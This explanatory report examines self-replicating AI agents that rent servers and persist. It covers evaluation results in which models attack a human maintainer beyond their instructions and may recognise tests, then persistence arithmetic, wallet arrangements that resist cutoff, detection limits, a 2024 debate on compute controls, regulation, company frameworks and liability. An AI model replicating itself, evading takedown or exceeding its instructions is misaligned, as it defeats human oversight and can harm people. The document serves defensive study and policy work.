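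The simulated cyber scenarios have the same problem. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation in only 2% of samples. The later Claude models attacked far less often but raised this possibility much more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the decline in attacks came from better alignment and how much from greater awareness of the test.

Researchers can measure only imperfectly whether a model suspects it is being tested. They read its written reasoning or question it afterwards, and the two methods can give different results. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 about the purpose of the test, it said 45% of the time that the test was an alignment evaluation. It may have had suspicions that it didn't write down, or the question may have given it the idea.

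Suspicion that the environment is fake can also make a model look worse than it is, because the model may take actions that it would avoid if people could get hurt. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of samples that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% attack rate may overstate how often it would attack on the real internet. The attacks still went beyond its instructions.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation. Some models also say this in ordinary use, and they can be wrong. Mythos 5 said the maintainer it was attacking was simulated, but the maintainer was a real person.

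## How could such a system be found and stopped, and who would be answerable for it?

An agent that rents a server runs only as long as the server's owner allows. If there is only one copy, switching off its machine stops it. If the agent can start new copies elsewhere, whether it is stopped depends on how fast people remove them.

### When a group of copies lasts

Qu and colleagues describe persistence as a race with a simple condition:

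rate of new copies > rate of takedowns

A rented server counts as a new copy only if the agent starts properly on it. If each copy starts another every ten days on average and survives for twenty, the number of copies will tend to double about every two weeks.

Because the condition concerns averages, a small group can meet it and still die out through bad luck. If launches and takedowns happen at random at those rates, a lineage that begins with one copy has a 50% chance of dying out, while one that begins with ten has about a 0.1% chance. The best time to stop such a system is therefore at the start, although that is also when it is hardest to notice.

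These calculations assume that takedowns are independent, so that losing one copy has no effect on the rest. This is often unrealistic, because copies of the same agent tend to depend on the same things. If a hundred copies each had an independent 50% chance of removal in a given month, the chance of losing all of them that month would be practically zero. But if all hundred used one account with a hosted model, and the provider had a 5% chance of closing it each month, the group would have only a 54% chance of lasting a year and a 5% chance of lasting five, however fast it started new copies.

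Copies can also share a financial weakness, since a developer who controls their only wallet can cut off money to the whole group. But Qu and colleagues describe another arrangement, in which each copy keeps a private wallet and pays part of its surplus, as a kind of tax, into one it shares with the developer. Emptying the shared wallet then costs the developer money but leaves the copies running. Early groups of copies could use either arrangement, since both pay the developer, so they may not have this weakness.

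The takedown rate may also rise as the group grows, since more copies mean more invoices, more complaints and more chances for someone to notice the pattern. Suppose each copy still starts another every ten days, but its daily risk of removal is 0.1% multiplied by the number of copies in existence. At 100 copies, removals would match new copies, and the group would stop growing but not die out.

Shutting down every running copy may not stop the system permanently either. In January 2021, police from eight countries took over the servers that controlled Emotet, a large network of hacked computers. Because the whole network depended on those servers, this disabled all of it at once, but Emotet was active again by November. Emotet's criminal operators could rebuild it. An agent that nobody maintained might not recover, but anyone who still had its files could launch it again.

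### Who can see what

Several kinds of organisation could interrupt an agent, but each normally sees only part of what it is doing:

| Who could act | What they can see | What they can stop | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model providers | Requests, replies and account details | Every copy that uses the account | No control over open-weight models running elsewhere |
| Cloud companies | Customer details, processor use and volume of network traffic | The machines they rent out | They don't usually inspect what a customer is running |
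| Payment firms | Who paid whom, when and how much | Cards, accounts and some digital tokens | They rarely know what a purchase is for |
| Online platforms | Posts, messages and sign-ins | Accounts and sales on their own sites | They can't stop the underlying program |
| Police and courts | Records they can order others to hand over | Machines and assets within their reach | They need legal grounds, and help from other countries |

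A model provider is best placed to recognise an agent because it can read the agent's instructions and plans. A cloud company can stop an agent most directly, but it may see only a customer with a busy server and a paid bill. Police can combine everyone's records, but they generally begin an investigation only after somebody reports a crime.

Qu and colleagues suggest monitoring for unusual patterns of automated resource buying, and adding costs or delays for fully automated participants. They prefer these preventive measures because an agent could operate across several providers and countries, while most regulation applies to a particular place or legal entity.

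Monitoring would produce many false alarms, because legitimate businesses also use software to rent servers at odd hours. Suppose a cloud company has a million customers, ten of which are agents that nobody is responsible for. A detector that caught 90% of those agents and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would flag nine agents and about 10,000 innocent customers. The company could hardly shut them all down, so it would need a simple second step, such as asking flagged customers to name a responsible person, before it suspended any machines.

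Sharing information between companies would help more than improving any single detector. A platform that bans an agent for spam normally has no reason to tell the agent's host, and the host has no reason to tell the model provider. If one of them told the others, they could look for related accounts. But customers have a legitimate interest in privacy, and companies may be reluctant to pass on suspicions that could be wrong.

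### Could governments cut off the compute?

A 2024 forum debate set out the main disagreement about whether society could keep such agents from getting compute. *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* (Segerie, 2024) began the debate by arguing that AI safety researchers were neglecting the danger. Segerie, who worked at a French AI safety centre, thought it would probably be too late to act once somebody released an open-weight model that could earn enough to support itself, copy itself and adapt to avoid shutdown. People could always download the model and start it again, and removing every copy would cost too much. Segerie put the chance of a gradual, irreversible loss of control at 60% if models reached that point, and called for an international non-proliferation treaty. Segerie thought people might still be able to stop earlier, clumsier versions if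 those caused enough disruption.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo took the opposite view, arguing that agents of roughly human ability would operate on the fringes of society, constantly resisting detection, with far less compute than the leading laboratories. A group spending millions of dollars would resemble a large criminal organisation, which the authorities have many ways to find. Ngo thought it would be hard to stop agents from making money through crime but relatively easy to stop them from paying for compute.

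Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, doubted that last claim. Governments would have to control who could buy or rent machines with eight data-centre processors, a standard size that many businesses use, to enforce such a restriction. Hjalmar Wijk, who had worked on METR's early tests, thought that shutting down every rogue AI operation "might be quite tough", according to *All of Hjalmar_Wijk's Comments + Replies*. He pointed to the large number of untracked processors worldwide, including gaming cards. Even if the United States and its allies bought up or confiscated gaming cards, other countries might choose looser rules to attract AI developers.

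But Wijk's claim was narrower than Segerie's. He thought the world could certainly limit the scale of rogue operations, keep them out of most of the processor supply, and weaken their position over time as governments handled new chips more carefully. He also didn't expect these skills alone to let an agent do catastrophic damage. Ngo and Wijk could therefore both be right, since Ngo was mainly discussing whether rogue agents could become large, and Wijk whether anyone could eliminate them all.

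Restrictions would have to cover smaller amounts of compute now than in 2024. Greenblatt guessed that a leading model of the period under discussion would need eight to twelve of the eight-processor machines. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model in December 2026, would fit on about three when heavily compressed, and some useful models run on a single processor. A rule that covered only large clusters would miss these smaller models, while one that covered every capable processor would also burden universities, small companies and people who play video games. Restrictions on compute will probably remain better at limiting the number of rogue agents, or limiting them to weaker models, than at preventing them altogether.

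This is close to Qu and colleagues' view that central control affects how common such agents are but not whether they exist. They also argue that rare agents would still matter, because early malware and botnets seemed marginal too. But their own persistence condition weakens the distinction. If controls remove agents faster than the agents copy themselves, every lineage eventually dies out, and such agents continue to exist only because people keep launching them. With ten launches a month and an average survival of half a month, for example, there would be about five agents at any time, none of which would have sustained itself for long.

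Whether such systems are stopped may depend as much on political will as on technical difficulty. One participant in the debate knew of no country where it was illegal for an autonomous AI to exist if it obeyed other laws, and put the chance that humanity would hunt down all such systems at around 60%. If the agents behaved like small, harmless companies, people who wanted to shut them down would struggle to show that anyone had been harmed. Segerie conceded that some of the post's wording had been too strong, but maintained that governments needed to set a limit at some point before AI reached human level.

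Ngo replied that a world able to pause AI development could also easily throttle stray agents. Greenblatt accepted that this reduced the risk, but thought that cutting off the agents completely could be considerably harder than slowing the laboratories, because the laboratories have human employees whom governments can find. He roughly guessed that powerful stray AI systems could make a serious attempt at a slowdown 20% less likely to succeed.

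### Customer checks for cloud companies

Governments regulate who may open a bank account much more strictly than who may rent a server. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule to narrow that difference. It would have required American cloud companies and their resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers and to report those training large AI models that could assist cyberattacks. Companies would have had to ask every customer for at least some information to find out which ones were foreign.

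The department had not issued a final rule by mid-2025. By then, President Trump had revoked the 2023 executive order that called for reporting of AI training, though the identity checks were based on a 2021 order. China is stricter, and its 2017 Cybersecurity Law requires many network services to collect customers' real identities.

The American draft would have been an imperfect fit for self-sustaining agents even if it had taken effect. Its reporting duty concerned training, and such an agent only has to run a model that somebody else has trained. The identity checks would have been more relevant, since they would have given investigators a name to start from. But a check at sign-up can't show who or what is using the account a year later. Banks have to keep watching for suspicious transactions and report them to the authorities. A comparable duty for cloud companies would address agents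 more directly, but it would be much more expensive and intrude much more on privacy.

### What developers must report

The European Union's AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose models on the developers of those that pose "systemic risk". The Act's explanatory text lists models that copy themselves among the dangers to consider. The accompanying code of practice, published in July 2025, treats loss of control as one of four risks that developers must always assess, and defines it as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but the Act is binding.

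Developers of these models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The code gives them five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including a model removing its own weights. An agent that signed up for a server and ran a publicly available model there would not have removed any weights, so this deadline would probably not apply. A developer might still have to report this if the agent caused serious harm to people, property or the environment.

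California's frontier AI law, signed in September 2025, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Loss of control counts as such an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get round controls also counts, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An agent that quietly supported itself and hurt nobody could fall outside both provisions.

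Both sets of rules apply to the companies that develop the most advanced models. They don't require a cloud company that discovers an unexplained agent among its customers to tell anyone, and they don't apply to a hobbyist who launches an agent and leaves it running unattended. The organisations most likely to notice a self-sustaining agent therefore mostly have no duty to report it.

### Autonomous replication in company safety frameworks

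Leading AI companies publish frameworks that list dangerous capabilities and the safeguards a model needs once it has them. Autonomous replication was prominent in the first versions but is less prominent in later ones.

Anthropic's 2023 policy required stricter safeguards for a model that showed early signs of being able to replicate by itself, defined as a 50% success rate on a set of test tasks. *The Problem*, an essay by MIRI, a nonprofit that wants AI development halted, quotes the company's earlier wording for a higher capability level, which covered replicating, gathering resources and avoiding shutdown. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced its replication threshold with a "checkpoint" for autonomy in general. Reaching the checkpoint would lead to more testing and faster preparation of safeguards, but would not automatically make those safeguards mandatory.

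According to the online summary *Autonomy Threat Models*, Anthropic's later policy has two threat models related to autonomy, neither of which is specifically about replication. One concerns AI systems that people rely on heavily, with wide access to sensitive assets and some ability to pursue goals and deceive. Such a system might take actions that make a later catastrophe much more likely. The other concerns AI that speeds up AI research.

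OpenAI made a similar change. In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, a model reached the highest risk level for autonomy if it could survive and replicate in the wild, at a profit, with minimal human instruction. The April 2025 version moved autonomous replication and adaptation to a list of "research categories". OpenAI studies these but doesn't set formal thresholds for them, because they don't yet meet its criteria for tracking. Those criteria include whether a severe harm is plausible, measurable and new, and whether it would be sudden or impossible to remedy.

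Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, came closest to describing the non-hacking route. Its autonomy threshold was a model that could acquire resources and use them to run additional copies of itself on rented hardware. The company's 2025 versions dropped this threshold and focused instead on a model's ability to do AI research and on whether it could reason about its own situation well enough to undermine human control.

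One possible reason for these changes comes from the 2024 debate, in which Ngo wrote that autonomous replication began mainly as a benchmark because it was easier to measure than the dangers it was meant to indicate, and that people later mistook it for a major threat in its own right. Buying compute takes less skill than expert hacking. Greenblatt still considered replication a reasonable threshold, since a model that can't replicate is unlikely to pose much direct danger. Such a threshold is most useful while models are below it. As models approach it, developers need to know which more serious capabilities those models have.

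Greenblatt also observed, in a reply to Wijk, that a model too weak to survive as a rogue agent could still cause serious problems with the access its own developer had given it. Anthropic's newer wording reflects the same concern. Developers are probably sensible to prioritize this risk, but doing so leaves the public with less information about whether a model could sustain itself without hacking. These companies no longer have a threshold that requires them to say when a model can earn money and rent its own hardware, unless they have restored one since those revisions. A company's framework also covers only its own models, so it would not restrict an agent built on somebody else's open weights.

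### Liability when nobody is in charge

When an AI system causes harm, courts look for a person or company behind it. Qu and colleagues cite a 2025 case in which a federal judge in Florida allowed a product liability claim to proceed against a chatbot's developers after a teenager's suicide. Because the claim was against the companies and people involved, nobody had to decide whether the chatbot itself was responsible.

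This approach becomes difficult if the operator is anonymous, as with the agent that attacked the Matplotlib maintainer, or has died or lost control. It is harder still if the agent has spent a year rewriting its strategies and starting altered copies, because a claimant would have to show that some choice by the original developer caused what a copy did many generations later. The maker of the underlying model would reply that thousands of people use the same model harmlessly. The host would say that it had only rented out a machine, but this defence weakens once somebody has told the host what the machine is doing.

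Legal risk also deters only people who expect to be caught. Qu and colleagues predict that liability will lead law-abiding companies to release fewer agents, but will have less effect on people who act anonymously, out of ideology or with malicious intent.

Their proposal to give the agent limited legal personality is meant to give claimants someone to pursue, because stop orders, audit demands and compensation awards all need a stable target that can hold assets and bear duties. A court could then freeze or seize the agent's funds. The law could also require the agent to post a bond, money set aside in advance to cover possible harm.

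Authorities may be able to freeze an AI agent's assets without treating the agent as a legal person. American courts already hear cases against property whose owner is unknown or out of reach, such as *United States v. 280 Virtual Currency Accounts*, which the government brought in 2020. To seize an asset, authorities still need either the key or the cooperation of a company that controls it. Legal personhood would add duties that apply before any harm occurs, such as registration and insurance. But agents with no responsible person behind them are the least likely to comply, so these duties would mainly affect agents whose sponsors are already easy to find.

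There may also be very little to seize. An agent with $1,000 that caused $100,000 of damage could pay 1% of the claim.

The main objection to the proposal is that it could protect developers from liability. If copies paid a tax to their developer, for instance, an agent could earn $50,000, keep $1,000 and send the developer the rest. If the agent alone were liable, its victims could claim only the $1,000. Developers would then have a financial reason to give an agent its own legal identity and as little money as possible.

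Qu and colleagues would therefore keep people liable if they materially helped to deploy the agent or profited from it, especially if they left out legally required safeguards. The payments that make the liability shield attractive would also be evidence of who benefited. This seems a better rule than making the agent solely responsible, but it depends on finding one of those people. If a developer took no income and left no trace, a victim could recover only what the agent still had.
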